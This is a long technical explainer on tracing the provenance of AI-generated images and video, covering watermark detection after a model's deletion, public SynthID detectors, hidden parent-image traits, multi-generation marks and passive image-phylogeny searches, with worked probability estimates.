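Without the key, an examiner might still detect a watermark from an older scheme, but probably not a well-designed modern one. Wang and colleagues note that Tree-Ring and the original Gaussian Shading reuse a pattern, and that averaging many marked images reveals it. If a closed provider's key is lost but thousands of its images survive, an investigator might therefore recover enough of the pattern to recognise it. PRC and Gaussian Shading++ aim to prevent this, although cryptographers have found weaknesses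 in the PRC design at practical settings.

Detection is also slow. Wang and colleagues' inversion took 19 seconds per image, so checking 10,000 images one at a time would take more than two days.

### Inverting with a related model

If the provider has deleted the model's weights but someone still has the key, an examiner can try to invert the image with a related model. Inversion requires no secret information. The substitute model's latent must have the same shape as the original's, because each watermark bit has its own position in the latent grid. According to Wang and colleagues, the estimated noise is less accurate when the inverting model differs from the one that made the image.

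Their tests of forged marks indirectly measure how much this matters. In one type of test, they used a second model to transfer a mark from a Stable Diffusion 2.1 image to a new image, and the detector then tried to read it using version 2.1. The detector found the mark in 92.2 to 96.9% of the new images when the second model was also version 2.1, and in 69.2 to 86.6% when it was the older version 1.5.

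In this test the mark had to survive two mismatches between models, because version 1.5 estimated the noise from a version 2.1 image and version 2.1 then estimated it from a version 1.5 image. An examiner with a substitute model faces only one mismatch, so 69 to 87% is probably too low an estimate for unedited images. In another type of forgery, 98 to 100% of the marks carried over between the two versions. That result is less useful because each figure comes from only 100 images and the program had adjusted each image to produce the desired noise.

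These two versions of Stable Diffusion are closely related, and other pairs of models may do worse. *Lossless Copyright Protection via Intrinsic Model Fingerprinting* (2026) reports a test on five latent diffusion models. Noise tuned to one model gave more than 96% correct bits on that model and about 55% on the others, barely better than chance. The signal was meant to fail on other models, so this doesn't show how an ordinary watermark would behave. A simpler version without that feature scored about 70% on most of the other models. At 70% per bit, a 64-bit message would reach the 48-bit threshold only about one time in four.

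A better inversion method may not help much. *FARI* (2026) notes that several methods developed for image editing leave the initial noise estimate unchanged, while others reduce the error but are often unstable. *OSI* (2026) instead trains a network to predict the sign of each noise value in one step, since the detector needs only the signs. This network is 20 times faster than ordinary inversion and more accurate. But it is built from the diffusion model's own network and trained on pairs of noise and images, so somebody would normally have to build it while the weights still exist. A company that refuses to release its weights may not want to release a network derived from them either.

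### Watermarks in video

A provider can mark each frame of a video as if it were a still image. According to PPC Land, SynthID works this way and marks the audio track separately. Detection doesn't depend on the order of the frames, and a single still from the video may be enough to find the watermark.

A mark can also extend across video frames, either with different parts of the message in different frames or as a faint pattern that the detector adds up over time. The mark can then be weaker in each frame. But the detector has to line up the frames correctly, so trimming the start, changing the speed or dropping frames can make it fail.

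Most platforms transcode uploaded video, decoding it and compressing it again, often at a lower resolution and data rate. Video compression stores some frames nearly whole and describes the others as changes from their neighbours. It saves space by discarding detail that viewers are unlikely to notice, which can include an invisible watermark, so the mark may be readable in some frames and not in others. If the platform also changes the frame rate, it may drop or blend frames.

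Combining many frames can make up for some of this damage, as the vote does in Gaussian Shading. But neighbouring frames look alike and tend to lose the same details, so combining them helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

SynthID-O's 99.72% result is for still images and can't be applied to transcoded video. In a particular case, an examiner can run the platform test used for manifests on a clip from a tool that adds the same watermark.

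Detectors often report results for separate parts of a video. In PPC Land's example, Google's Gemini app finds a watermark in the audio between the tenth and twentieth seconds and none in the picture. That would suggest that AI generated or edited the sound in that stretch, but the origin of the pictures would remain unknown. Testing more segments raises the chance of a false alarm. If each one-second segment has a 0.1% false positive rate and the errors are independent, an unmarked one-minute clip has about a 6% chance of at least one false alarm. A single flagged second is therefore much weaker evidence of a watermark than a continuous run of flagged seconds.

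### The public detectors in late 2026

Google opened its SynthID Detector website to the public in October 2026, and Kohli (2026) announced it on 7 October in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. The site accepts images, video and audio, and users have to sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. It reads the watermarks of Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao and should soon read Apple's, according to Simons (2026) in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*. The site doesn't necessarily cover every company that uses SynthID. For example, PPC Land lists the audio company ElevenLabs as an adopter, but it is not one of the four companies whose watermarks the site reads.

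The site gives one of two results, which Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, describes from its help page:

- "Watermark detected" means that an AI model that uses SynthID probably generated or edited the file.
- "Watermark not detected" means that the site found no confident signal, which does not rule out AI.

A positive result can also identify the company. A screenshot in GadgetBond's *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone* (2026) shows a video with the message that it was made with Google AI. The message identifies the company but not the account. As with signed metadata, a real photograph retouched with a Google tool may give the same result as an invented scene.

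The site shows which segments of a video or audio file contain a mark, but for images it reports only whether there is one. *SynthID Detector*, Google's 2025 announcement of an earlier version for testers, said the results would highlight the parts of the content most likely to be watermarked.

Rijo found no error rates in the site's documents, but according to the help page, the detector can, very rarely, find a mark in a file that never had one. Google says people make a million SynthID verification requests a day across its products. If all of those files were unmarked, even a 0.1% false positive rate would mean 1,000 wrongly flagged files a day.

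Google's detection site has daily limits and bans automated bulk checking, so an examiner can't use it to measure the error rate on a large set of known files. Google deletes uploads after the check but keeps a short code computed from each file for 24 hours, which could matter if the evidence is confidential. The detector runs only on Google's servers, so the same test may not be available later. An examiner should therefore save the result, the date and the exact file.

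OpenAI's verification page for images gives a positive result if it finds either the company's SynthID watermark or a trusted C2PA manifest from the company. If heavy compression destroyed the watermark but left the manifest intact, OpenAI's page could identify the image while Google's site found nothing. OpenAI says that errors are rare and that a positive result does not show that the image is accurate or unedited.

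Simons notes that OpenAI's page reads only OpenAI's SynthID marks and that the Gemini app reads only Google's. An examiner who doesn't know the provider should start with the SynthID Detector website, which covers both companies, and then use OpenAI's page to check for a manifest.

### Why "not detected" is weak evidence

The 99.72% detection rate applies only to images that SynthID-O marked. If an image's generator never used SynthID, the chance of a positive result is the false positive rate.

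OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images in May 2026, according to PPC Land. That was a month after it closed Sora's app and website, so the reporter's Sora clip from late 2025 should give "not detected" even in its original form.

A provider that uses SynthID may still leave some images unmarked. Gowal and colleagues explain that a system can skip nearly uniform images, because hiding a mark in them is difficult. A plain logo, for example, might never have had a mark.

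If the provider did mark the file, later edits may have weakened the mark, and regeneration by an outside tool can do more damage than ordinary edits. The detector must also reject faint signals to keep false alarms rare. Gowal and colleagues describe a way for a detector to abstain when the evidence is unclear, but the public site has only two results, so a mark just below the threshold gives the same result as no mark.

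The help page recommends uploading the highest-quality version available. An examiner who has only a small, heavily compressed copy should look for an earlier or larger one before relying on a negative result.

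## Reading a hidden mark that identifies the parent image

The public detectors can show which company's tool made or edited a file, but not which picture the tool started from. A provider can also hide a mark that identifies that picture, called the parent. In a scheme that Chang and Echizen published in May 2026, every new image contains a trait, a short code computed from its parent. They call this steganographic inheritance, after steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.

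### How the code gets from parent to offspring

When a user gives the generator a picture to edit, the provider's software works in three steps:

1. A program called a projector turns the parent into a trait, which is normally 64 bits long.
2. The generator makes the new image, the offspring.
3. An encoder changes the offspring's pixels slightly to hide the trait in them.

An examiner who later wants to know where the offspring came from reverses the process:

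1. A decoder extracts the trait from the image in question.
2. The projector computes a trait for every candidate in the pool.
3. The program nominates the candidate whose trait agrees with the extracted one on the most bits. If even the best candidate falls below a threshold, the program returns no match.

The extraction and comparison require the decoder, the same projector and a copy of the parent, but not the generator, so the test still works after the provider has deleted its model. The test doesn't need the provider's records either, because anyone with the parent and the projector can recompute the parent's trait.

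The parent doesn't need a mark of its own. In the reporter's case, the background editor would have had to write the trait, because it made the clip from the Sora original. If it had, the reporter could match the clip to the original even though Sora never used the scheme. This assumes that somebody still has the original and that the scheme works for video. Chang and Echizen tested only still images, though they suggest the scheme could extend to text, audio and video.

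A provider could also save the traits of the pictures it receives and discard the pictures. A billion 64-bit traits take up only 8 gigabytes. But a match would then point to an entry in a list, and the examiner could not check the match against the parent picture.

### Turning a picture into a trait

A projector should give nearly the same trait for a recompressed copy of a picture and an unrelated trait for any other picture. These two aims conflict when the pool contains pictures that look alike. Chang and Echizen tested five projectors:

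- SHA-256 is a cryptographic hash, so two different pictures have unrelated traits however similar they look.
- pHash is a perceptual hash.
- ResNet, CLIP and DINO are neural networks that describe a picture's content as a long list of numbers. ResNet learned from labelled pictures, CLIP from pictures with text, and DINO from pictures alone.

To shorten a network's list of numbers f to 64 bits, the program multiplies it by a fixed matrix of random values and keeps only the signs:

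t_i = 1 if r_i · f > 0, and 0 otherwise

where r_i is row i of the matrix. If the angle between two pictures' lists is θ, a random row gives both the same sign with probability 1 − θ/π. Unrelated pictures with lists at right angles agree on about half their bits, while two pictures with lists 36 degrees apart agree on about 80%. The program generates the matrix from a seed. An examiner who has the right network but not the seed can't reproduce the traits.

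### Hiding the trait

Chang and Echizen also compared five ways to hide a trait. Two of these, quantisation index modulation (QIM) and improved spread spectrum (ISS), are classical methods that need no trained model. They work on the frequencies of the image's brightness, much as JPEG compression does. For each bit, the program combines many frequency values into one number, using a random pattern generated from a seed. QIM moves that number to the nearest point on one of two interleaved scales, one for 0 and one for 1. ISS pushes the number up or down, and the decoder reads the bit from its sign.

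HiDDeN, StegaStamp and CHAS use neural networks. Chang and Echizen's CHAS adds faint wave patterns at several scales and adjusts their strength to suit the picture.

Every method's decoder recovered at least 99.7% of the bits from unedited images. The methods differ more in how many bits they can hide, how much they distort the picture, and what happens when a generative tool edits it. In the table, a higher PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) means less distortion.

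| Method | Bits | PSNR | After inpainting | After a global edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QIM | 64 | 40.0 dB | Near chance | Near chance |
| ISS | 64 | 41.0 dB | Near chance | Near chance |
| HiDDeN | 30 | 34.0 dB | Near chance | Near chance |
| StegaStamp | 56 | 30.2 dB | Second best | Best |
| CHAS | 64 | 34.3 dB | Best | Weaker than StegaStamp |

Inpainting replaces one region of a picture, and the global edits changed the season of the whole scene. The third kind of generative edit, style transfer, repaints a picture in the style of an artwork such as *The Starry Night*. After style transfer, QIM and ISS still recovered the trait well above chance, which is surprising for methods that are decades old.

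Chang and Echizen suggest that StegaStamp survives global edits because its developers meant it for photographs of physical objects, where rain, snow and fog are common. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

They also applied 14 ordinary operations at increasing strength. These changed light (brightness, contrast, exposure), colour (saturation, warmth, tint), detail (blur, sharpness, grain, JPEG compression) and geometry (cropping, rotation, horizontal and vertical perspective). QIM and ISS withstood colour changes and moderate changes in light but did badly on geometric changes. CHAS was the most robust of the five to geometric changes, so it would be the natural choice for a file that somebody might crop, like the reporter's. But the provider has to choose a method when it generates the image, before it knows how people will alter the file.

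### Finding the parent among 1,600 images

To test the whole system, Chang and Echizen built family trees from 100 photographs in COCO, a public research collection, reduced to 256 × 256 pixels. They used three generative tools, one for each kind of edit, and never used the same tool twice in a chain. Each photograph therefore had three offspring, each of those had two, and each of those had one:

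100 + 300 + 600 + 600 = 1,600 images

The three tools each had four variants, such as four artworks or four seasons, which makes 12 kinds of generative edit. The program hid the parent's trait in the offspring at every step.

In the main test, Chang and Echizen used CHAS to hide the traits. They applied the ordinary operations to all the images, both parents and offspring, and the program had to pick the closest candidate, with no option to return no match. With no edits, all five projectors found the right parent almost every time. With even mild edits, SHA-256's accuracy fell sharply. The other four were largely unaffected by changes in light and colour. DINO and pHash were the most robust to changes in detail, and DINO and ResNet to changes in geometry.

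SHA-256 failed because the test altered the parents. If an examiner has the exact original, its SHA-256 trait is still correct, and the match depends only on how many bits the decoder can read from the offspring. SHA-256 is useless if the examiner has only a copy downloaded from social media.

For the generative edits, Chang and Echizen report how many bits survived. They don't report how often the program then found the parent, but their formula gives an estimate of that rate.

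### How many bits have to survive

Suppose that each bit extracted from the offspring agrees with the true parent's trait with probability q, and with an unrelated candidate's trait with probability p. If the bits are independent and a trait has n of them, the number of agreeing bits follows a binomial distribution in both cases:

P(H* = k) = C(n, k) · q^k · (1 − q)^(n−k) for the true parent

P(H = j) = C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n−j) for an unrelated candidate

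If the parent agrees on k bits, it ranks first only if every other candidate agrees on fewer than k. For one candidate, that probability is P(H < k), the sum of P(H = j) from j = 0 to k − 1. With N candidates in the pool, all N − 1 others have to fall short, so the probability is P(H < k)^(N−1). Adding up all the possible values of k gives the chance of finding the parent:

accuracy = Σ P(H* = k) · P(H < k)^(N−1), summed from k = 0 to k = n

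This counts a tie as a failure and assumes that the parent is in the pool.

With 64 bits and p = 0.5, an unrelated candidate matches on 32 bits on average, but the best of 1,599 unrelated candidates typically matches on about 45. If the decoder reads the parent's bits with 90% accuracy, the parent matches on about 58, far more than the best unrelated candidate. At 75% accuracy the parent matches on about 48, only slightly more, and at 60% it matches on about 38, usually fewer.

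The first column of results in the table covers this case. The other two cover a larger pool and candidates that agree more often than chance because they resemble the parent.

| Bits read correctly | 1,600 candidates, p = 0.5 | 1 million candidates, p = 0.5 | 1,600 candidates, p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| 75% | 73% | 18% | 17% |
| 60% | 3% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

So a method can recover a trait well above chance, as QIM and ISS did after style transfer, and still help little in finding the parent image. A claim that a trait "survived" an edit needs to include the percentage of correct bits and the size of the pool.

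The formula also assumes that the examiner's copy of the parent gives exactly the trait that the provider computed. Compression may have changed some of its bits. If the decoder reads a bit correctly with probability a, and the projector gives the same bit for the examiner's copy with probability b, the two traits agree on that bit with probability

q = a · b + (1 − a) · (1 − b)

because two errors cancel out. With a and b both at 0.9, q is 0.82, and the chance of finding the parent among 1,600 candidates falls from 99.99% to about 97%. With SHA-256, b is 0.5 for any altered copy. Then q is also 0.5 however well the decoder works, and the program is guessing.

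In practice, bit errors are rarely independent, because one crop can damage many bits at once. The formula is therefore better for comparing cases than for estimating the odds in any one case.

### When the parent may be missing

An examiner seldom knows that the parent is in the pool, so the program needs a threshold for declaring a match. If it requires 52 of 64 bits to agree, a pool of 1,600 unrelated pictures should produce a false match for only about one query in 2,700. But the threshold also rejects genuine parents. At 75% bit accuracy, the parent ranks first 73% of the time but reaches 52 bits only 16% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 48 bits raises the 16% to 57%, but about 6% of queries whose parent is missing then produce a false match. Tests in which the program always names a candidate therefore overstate accuracy in most real cases.

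Chang and Echizen tested thresholds by mixing unrelated images into the pool and by removing some of the related ones. Adding unrelated images didn't affect the share of true pairs that the program found, but more of its matches were wrong. SHA-256 gave the best balance of missed and false matches across these tests, followed by DINO and ResNet, then CLIP, then pHash.

This is nearly the reverse of what the editing tests would suggest, because related images resemble each other. pHash gives similar traits to a parent and its siblings, so the program can accept a sibling by mistake. With SHA-256, a sibling is no more likely to match than an unrelated image. An examiner using a projector other than SHA-256 should look at the two highest-scoring candidates, because two close relatives with nearly equal scores leave the direct parent in doubt.

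### What an outside tool does to the chain

Chang and Echizen warn that once an outside tool has made an image without adding a trait, later images may carry no trace of their true lineage. Suppose a participating tool makes image B from image A, giving B a trait that describes A, and an outside tool then makes C from B. C will contain either nothing readable or the remains of B's trait. If the decoder can still read that trait, the program will identify A as C's parent, although A is its grandparent. When an outside tool may have been involved, a match is therefore better evidence that A is an ancestor of C than that A is its parent.

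If a participating tool then makes D from C, it hides C's trait in D as usual, so an examiner can link D to C but not C to B. One outside step breaks only one link, though that may be the link the examiner needs.

How much of an old mark survives editing depends heavily on the tool. *Are Watermarked Images Editable?* (2026) reports a test of SleeperMark, an image watermark, at a false positive rate of 1%. The detector found the mark in 99.9% of church pictures edited with DiffusionCLIP but in only 33.9% of those edited with FLUX.1 Kontext. Retraining the decoder on up to 3,200 FLUX edits didn't help, which suggests that the editing had erased the information. The proposed remedy is to make the editing tool preserve the mark, but that again requires the toolmaker's cooperation.

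Anyone who obtained the encoder could also hide any picture's trait in an unrelated image. A match is therefore only as trustworthy as the provider's control over its encoder, and that control may weaken when a company closes and sells or publishes its software. Chang and Echizen do not settle how much weight a court should give an extracted trait.

### Recovering more than one generation

A trait identifies only the direct parent. If every image in a chain from A to D survives, an examiner can match D to C, C to B and B to A to rebuild the tree. If B is lost, C's trait matches nothing in the pool, and nothing connects C to A even if A is there.

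Chang and Echizen suggest that an image might carry the traits of several ancestors. Adding a new trait while leaving the old one in place would probably fail. Petrov, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *On the Coexistence and Ensembling of Watermarks*, applied eight watermarking methods in pairs to 1,020 images. When they used the same method twice, they never recovered the first message in full. A decoder returns only one message, so it can't report the two separately even if traces of both remain. *WARP* (2026), a benchmark of image watermarks, also finds that applying the same method a second time effectively removes the first mark.

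Marks made with different methods interfere less with each other. Petrov and colleagues found that many pairs of marks could share an image with only a moderate loss for the first mark and almost none for the second. So a provider could in principle use a different method for each generation. But it would run out of methods in a long chain, and each extra mark lowers image quality.

Training can reduce the interference. In *Signpost Watermarking*, Agarwal, Asnani and Collomosse (2026) designed a 32-bit mark that identifies which other watermark software should look for in an image. Adding an earlier mark of this kind on top of Adobe's TrustMark lowered the share of TrustMark bits read correctly from 99.6% to 72.3%, while adding their own mark lowered it only to 98.8%.

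Storing an image's history in layers of marks predates AI image editing. *Multiple Watermarking Algorithm Based on Spread Transform Dither Modulation* (2016) describes a classical method that puts several marks in the same part of an image and reads each one independently, so an image can gain a mark at every stage of its circulation. But in a chain of AI edits, a generator redraws the picture before the next mark is added. None of these experiments on combining marks included that step, so their results are probably better than a provider could achieve in practice.

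Re-marking also mixes up two kinds of provenance. *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (2026) notes that a new watermark on an edited image records where the edit came from but overwrites the link to the original. It recommends recording "derived from" separately from "author of", ideally in signed logs.

A more promising approach is to write the image's history again into every new version. Li, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Image Watermarking With Memory Across Reissuance*, did this for a publisher that revises an image several times. Their program divides the image into a 16 × 16 grid and uses 160 of the 256 cells for labels, each recording the version in which the publisher last approved a change to that cell. When the publisher approves a new version, the program puts a new label in the changed cells and rewrites the inherited labels in the others, so the old labels never have to survive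 a series of edits.

Each label is only two bits long, computed with a secret key from the version and the position of the cell. A wrong version matches by chance a quarter of the time. With four versions in the history, a cell rules out all three wrong ones with probability

(3/4)³ ≈ 42%

so most cells are ambiguous on their own. A neural network resolves them by looking at their neighbours, because edits tend to cover connected areas. On the ambiguous cells, it raised accuracy from 26% to 88%.

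Li and colleagues tested this on 480 photographs with four AI editors that redraw the whole picture. The program read a median of 93.13% of the labels correctly after three revisions and 86.88% after seven. Accuracy stayed above 90% in all but two of 31 tests of ordinary handling. The exceptions were very heavy JPEG compression and shrinking the image to 192 pixels.

This is the best available evidence that one file can preserve several generations of its history. Reading that history requires the decoder, the publisher's key and the list of versions, but not the editors or the earlier images. The result shows which approved version each region dates from, which is less than a family tree would show, and all the versions have to come from one publisher. For the reporter's clip, OpenAI and the editor's company would have had to share a key and a register of versions. An edit that the publisher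 never approved gets no label of its own, although the program recognised 94% of such edits as unapproved when told which image's history to check.

### Marks that record the edit

A trait shows which picture an image was made from, but not how the tool changed it. Chang and Echizen (2025), in *Tell-Tale Watermarks for Explanatory Reasoning in Synthetic Media Forensics*, hid three reference patterns in an image to reveal those changes. A blank canvas shows where somebody replaced content, a colour wheel shifts with the picture's colours, and a wave pattern turns and stretches as the picture does. The examiner's program extracts the distorted patterns and searches for the sequence of edits that best explains them.

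The program estimated rotation, shifting, scaling and shearing almost perfectly, but was less accurate on brightness, contrast and saturation. Its outline of the replaced region overlapped the true one by 0.6 to 0.7 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. The examiner doesn't need the parent image, because the patterns are known in advance.

*AngelFingerprint* (2026) instead hides a numerical summary of the user's editing instruction in every edited image. For the reporter's clip, such a mark might show that someone asked for a new background, but not that the clip came from Sora. A provider could combine either kind of mark with a trait if the mark and trait don't interfere.

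### Recovering the source image itself

A trait can only confirm a parent that the examiner already has. *Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics*, published in September 2026, describes a way to reconstruct a missing one. The provider alters the user's picture slightly before giving it to the generator, and a decoder later recovers the picture from the output. With E for the encoder, G for the generator and D for the decoder:

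output = G(E(source))

recovered source = D(query)

The provider trains the encoder and the decoder together and leaves the generator unchanged.

A decoder returns a picture for any image, including one from another company's generator. The program therefore checks its answer by sending the recovered source through the whole process again and comparing the result with the query:

rebuilt = G(E(recovered source))

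error = average absolute difference between the pixels of the rebuilt image and those of the query

If the error is 20 or less, the program attributes the query to this generator. This check requires running the generator again, so once the provider has deleted the model, an examiner with the decoder can still recover a candidate source but can't use this check to determine whether the generator made the query.

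The check separated the images cleanly while the generator was available. Errors ranged from 2.65 to 13.28 for the system's own output and were at least 33 for real photographs and other generators' images. The reported accuracy was 100%, but the developers set the threshold at 20 after seeing these ranges, so the result is weaker evidence of accuracy on new images. They also didn't test compressed, cropped or edited images.

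The tests used Pix2Pix and CycleGAN, two older generators that turn one kind of picture into another, such as a plan of a façade into a photograph. An examiner would probably need the original prompt and seed, as well as the model, to rebuild a diffusion editor's output closely enough for this check.

Even without the generator, an examiner could use the recovered source, a rough copy with an average PSNR of 26 dB, to search an archive or a user's files for the original. A close match would support the link between the two images, but it could not replace the missing check because nobody has measured how often such a search would find the wrong picture.

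## Searching for the parent when there is no mark

If nobody hid a trait in a file, an examiner can still look for its parent by comparing the file with other media. The search can find the parent only if it is among those media, and it relies on whatever the two still have in common.

### From edit detectors to family trees

Researchers first developed these searches for ordinary edits such as cropping and recompression. *Image Provenance Analysis at Scale* (Moreira, Bharati and colleagues, 2018) credits Kennedy and Chang with the idea that colours and small details in two pictures could show which was the likely parent. Kennedy and Chang's method needed a separate detector for each edit on a fixed list, such as scaling, cropping and inserted content. Dias and colleagues replaced the detectors with a single number for each pair of images, called the dissimilarity, and built a family tree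 from these numbers. They called this image phylogeny, after the study of evolutionary descent in biology.

In a tree, each image has one parent, but a beach photo with a shark pasted into it has two. Oliveira and colleagues extended the method to these two-parent composites. NIST, the US standards institute, then proposed graphs, in which an image can have any number of parents, and introduced the term "image provenance" for the wider task.

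Bharati, Moreira and colleagues (2017), in *U-Phylogeny*, set out the usual way to compute the dissimilarity from image i to image j:

1. The program finds small distinctive regions in both images, such as corners, and pairs up those that look alike.
2. It uses the pairs to work out how to shift, turn and stretch image i so that it lines up with image j.
3. It adjusts the colours and compression of image i to match.
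4. It measures the difference that remains, pixel by pixel.

A low number means that ordinary edits could have turned i into j.

### An example with four images

Take a colour photograph A, a crop of it B, a copy of B with a caption pasted on it C, and a black-and-white copy of the whole photograph D. The dissimilarities might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| From \ to | A | B | C | D |
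|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| B | 30 | – | 5 | 34 |
| C | 33 | 12 | – | 36 |
| D | 25 | 27 | 29 | – |

The numbers differ by direction because cropping and removing colour throw information away. The program can crop A to get B, but it can't recover A from B because B is missing the edges of the picture.

A method that Dias and colleagues introduced, oriented Kruskal, builds the tree by going through the links from the lowest number to the highest:

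1. A → B (3): accept.
2. B → C (5): accept.
3. A → C (7): skip, because C already has a parent.
4. A → D (8): accept. The tree now connects all four images, and only A has no parent, so A is the original.

This is the correct history, but the method is less reliable when an image is missing. Without B, the program links A directly to C, mistaking an earlier ancestor for the parent. Without A, it accepts B → C (5) and then D → B (27), so it identifies the black-and-white copy as the parent of the crop, although both came from A. The method connects every image in the set, however poor the match, so an examiner needs to set an upper limit on the dissimilarity. In the set without A, a limit of 20 would correctly leave D unconnected.

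The same approach can work for video if the program first lines up the clips in time. A trimmed start is then a clue to which clip is the parent, just as a crop is for images, because trimming can only shorten a clip.

### Searching a million images

A pool of a million images has about 500 billion pairs to compare. Moreira and colleagues' program therefore starts by cutting the pool to 100 candidates. It describes each image by up to 5,000 small regions. For each region in the query, it finds the most similar regions in the pool and counts each match as a vote for the image that contains it. An image that shares only one small object with the query can still get enough votes to become a candidate. The program then searches again, using the retrieved images that are not near-copies of the query. This can find indirect relatives, such as an earlier version of the photo that supplied the shark.

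In a test that searched more than a million images with 65 queries from NIST, the top 50 results contained an average of 90.7% of the related images, compared with 60.9% for an earlier system.

Working out how the images were related was much harder. To choose the direction of a link, the program aligned each image to the other and compared the mutual information from the two alignments, which measures how well the pixel values in one image predict those in the other. The table gives the results when the program started with only the related images. Each score combines the share of true items that the program found with the share of its answers that were right, and 1 is perfect. The middle column comes from a simpler method that ignores direction.

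| Test set | Images | Links, ignoring direction | Links with direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST: 65 histories made by hand | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Professional: 80 sets of 75 images, each built around an artist's composite | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Reddit: 184 "Photoshop battles", in which users alter a posted picture for fun | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

So the program was good at recognising related images but poor at working out which came from which. On the NIST set, the score for directed links was higher, at 0.35, when the program had to find the images itself. Moreira and colleagues explain that more related images also create more ways to connect them wrongly. On Reddit, some true links are based on a joke, such as a stranger who looks like somebody in the parent image, and the two pictures may share no content.

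### Other clues to direction

Sometimes the pixels don't show which picture was made from the other. *Beyond Pixels* (Bharati, Moreira and colleagues, 2018) shows two pictures that differ by one male lion, which somebody could have added or removed. The dates in the files showed that the picture without the lion was older. When the paper's program used dates and other metadata to choose the direction of each link, its score for directed links rose from 0.124 to 0.445 on the NIST set. The Reddit images had lost their useful metadata, so the program used the dates of the posts, which raised the score there from 0.037 to 0.085. Dates can be wrong or forged, and a post's date shows only when somebody shared the picture.

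Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Accurate Image Provenance Analysis*, use JPEG compression as a clue, because an edited picture has often been compressed twice and its source only once. They trained a network to spot the difference, and it scored 0.26 for directed links on the Reddit set, compared with 0.08 for the 2018 method in their tests. *Image Provenance Analysis via Graph Encoding with Vision Transformer* (2024) describes a network that learns from the shape of the whole graph as well as from pairs of images, but it also scored only 0.08 on that set. The compression clue may fail on files from social media, since the platform may have compressed the source again. A generative editor also redraws the pixels that held the traces of the first compression.

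Lai and colleagues' system is also much faster, taking an average of 3.0 seconds to search ten million images, compared with about 12 minutes for the 2018 method. It saves time by storing known links between images in its database. If a query resembles image C and the database already links C to image A, the program can return A even if A looks nothing like the query. Adding this step to the 2018 search raised the share of related images in its first ten results from 46% to 67% on one NIST set. The step helps only if somebody has already recorded the right links.

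### Why generative editing breaks the search

Chang and Echizen point out that passive searches assume that related images resemble each other and that a parent explains its child better than the child explains its parent. Generative editing can violate both assumptions.

The first fails on their example of two photographs of one person, only one of which was the source. Because only the face carries over, a search for matching regions may find neither photograph. A search by face can find both, but it may rank the wrong one first if its expression is closer to the one in the new picture. The examiner could tell them apart only by a detail that appears in one photograph and survived in the new picture, such as a healing cut.

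AI colouring breaks the second assumption. In the four-image example, if the black-and-white picture D was the original and somebody made A by colouring it with an AI tool, the program could still turn A into D by removing the colour, but couldn't turn D into A. It would therefore name A as the parent, as confidently as before. AI tools that remove captions or extend a picture beyond its frame can reverse the apparent direction in the same way. If the reporter finds a wider version of the clip, it could be the Sora original or an extended version of the cropped copy.

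Adding a generative model to the comparison program would not solve this. Chang and Echizen note that a capable model may reconstruct a parent from its child at least as easily as the reverse, so the two dissimilarities might be nearly equal or wrongly identify the child as the parent.

### Training a search on AI edits

A search engine can learn which features tend to survive AI editing. Origin identification is the task of finding the picture that an image-to-image model started from, and in 2025 researchers built a large test for it. For training, they had GPT-4o write 20 editing prompts for each of 100,000 photographs, then used Stable Diffusion 2 to make two million edited images. For the test, seven diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion 2, each edited 5,000 photographs, and the search engine had to find each original among a million pictures.

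Existing search networks did badly. The best of them, which its developers had designed to find altered copies, ranked the right original first for only 25.7% of the queries. Training on the new data helped, but mostly for the model that had made the training images:

| Search method | Right original first, edits by Stable Diffusion 2 | Average for the six other models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network trained on the edited pairs | 83.2% | 46.5% |
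| Stable Diffusion 2's encoder, without further training | 47.0% | 43.0% |
| The same encoder with a trained matrix | 86.6% | 84.5% |

The last method works because of how these models edit. The program adds noise ε to the original's latent z₀ and then removes the network's estimate of that noise, ε̂. If it did this in a single step, the new latent z′ would differ from the original by

z′ − z₀ = (b_t / a_t) · (ε − ε̂)

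The difference is small if the estimate is good. It can grow as the program adds more noise, because that raises b_t / a_t, the ratio of noise to original. The researchers trained a matrix W to suppress this difference, so that z′W is close to z₀W for a picture and its edited version but not for unrelated pictures. Real editing takes many steps, so the formula explains the idea but doesn't guarantee a result. The test results are better evidence that the method transfers to other models.

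This is useful after a closure because the search always uses the same public encoder and doesn't need the model that made the edit. Lower image quality also had little effect on it. On the six other models, the strongest blur lowered its average precision by 3.7 percentage points, and the strongest JPEG compression lowered it by only 0.3.

The method was not designed for tools such as IP-Adapter, which take features from a picture instead of adding noise to it, so the formula gives no reason to expect similar latents. Such a tool could make the new portrait in the two-photographs example. The test also always included the right original among its million pictures, so the accuracy figures don't cover cases where the parent is missing.

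### Testing one candidate by editing it again

Once a search has found a plausible parent, an examiner can test it by trying to repeat the edit. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EditTrack*, do this for a candidate and a query in three steps:

1. A captioning model describes both pictures, and the program combines the descriptions into an editing prompt.
2. Each editing tool on a list applies that prompt to the candidate and, separately, to the query.
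3. The program compares all the results with the query, using six measures of similarity, and a classifier decides whether one of the tools made the query from the candidate.

If a tool made the query from the candidate, using it on the candidate again should give a similar picture, even with a slightly different prompt. Using it on the query should change little, because the query already matches the prompt.

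With five editing tools, the classifier accepted 97.8% of 500 true pairs and wrongly accepted 4 of 400 false ones. The results were worse when Jiang and colleagues left one tool, FireFlow, out of the training and let the classifier output "unseen model". It still recognised 91% of the FireFlow edits as edits of the candidate, but it wrongly accepted about 22% of the false pairs. At that rate, an examiner who tested 50 wrong candidates could expect about 11 false matches, so a match with an unknown tool is weak evidence.

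The false pairs also left out the hardest case, an AI-edited picture paired with a close lookalike of its real parent. Some consisted of two similar but unedited pictures, such as two frames from one video, and others paired an AI-edited picture with an unrelated one. The low error rate therefore doesn't show that the test could tell which of two photographs of the same person was the parent.

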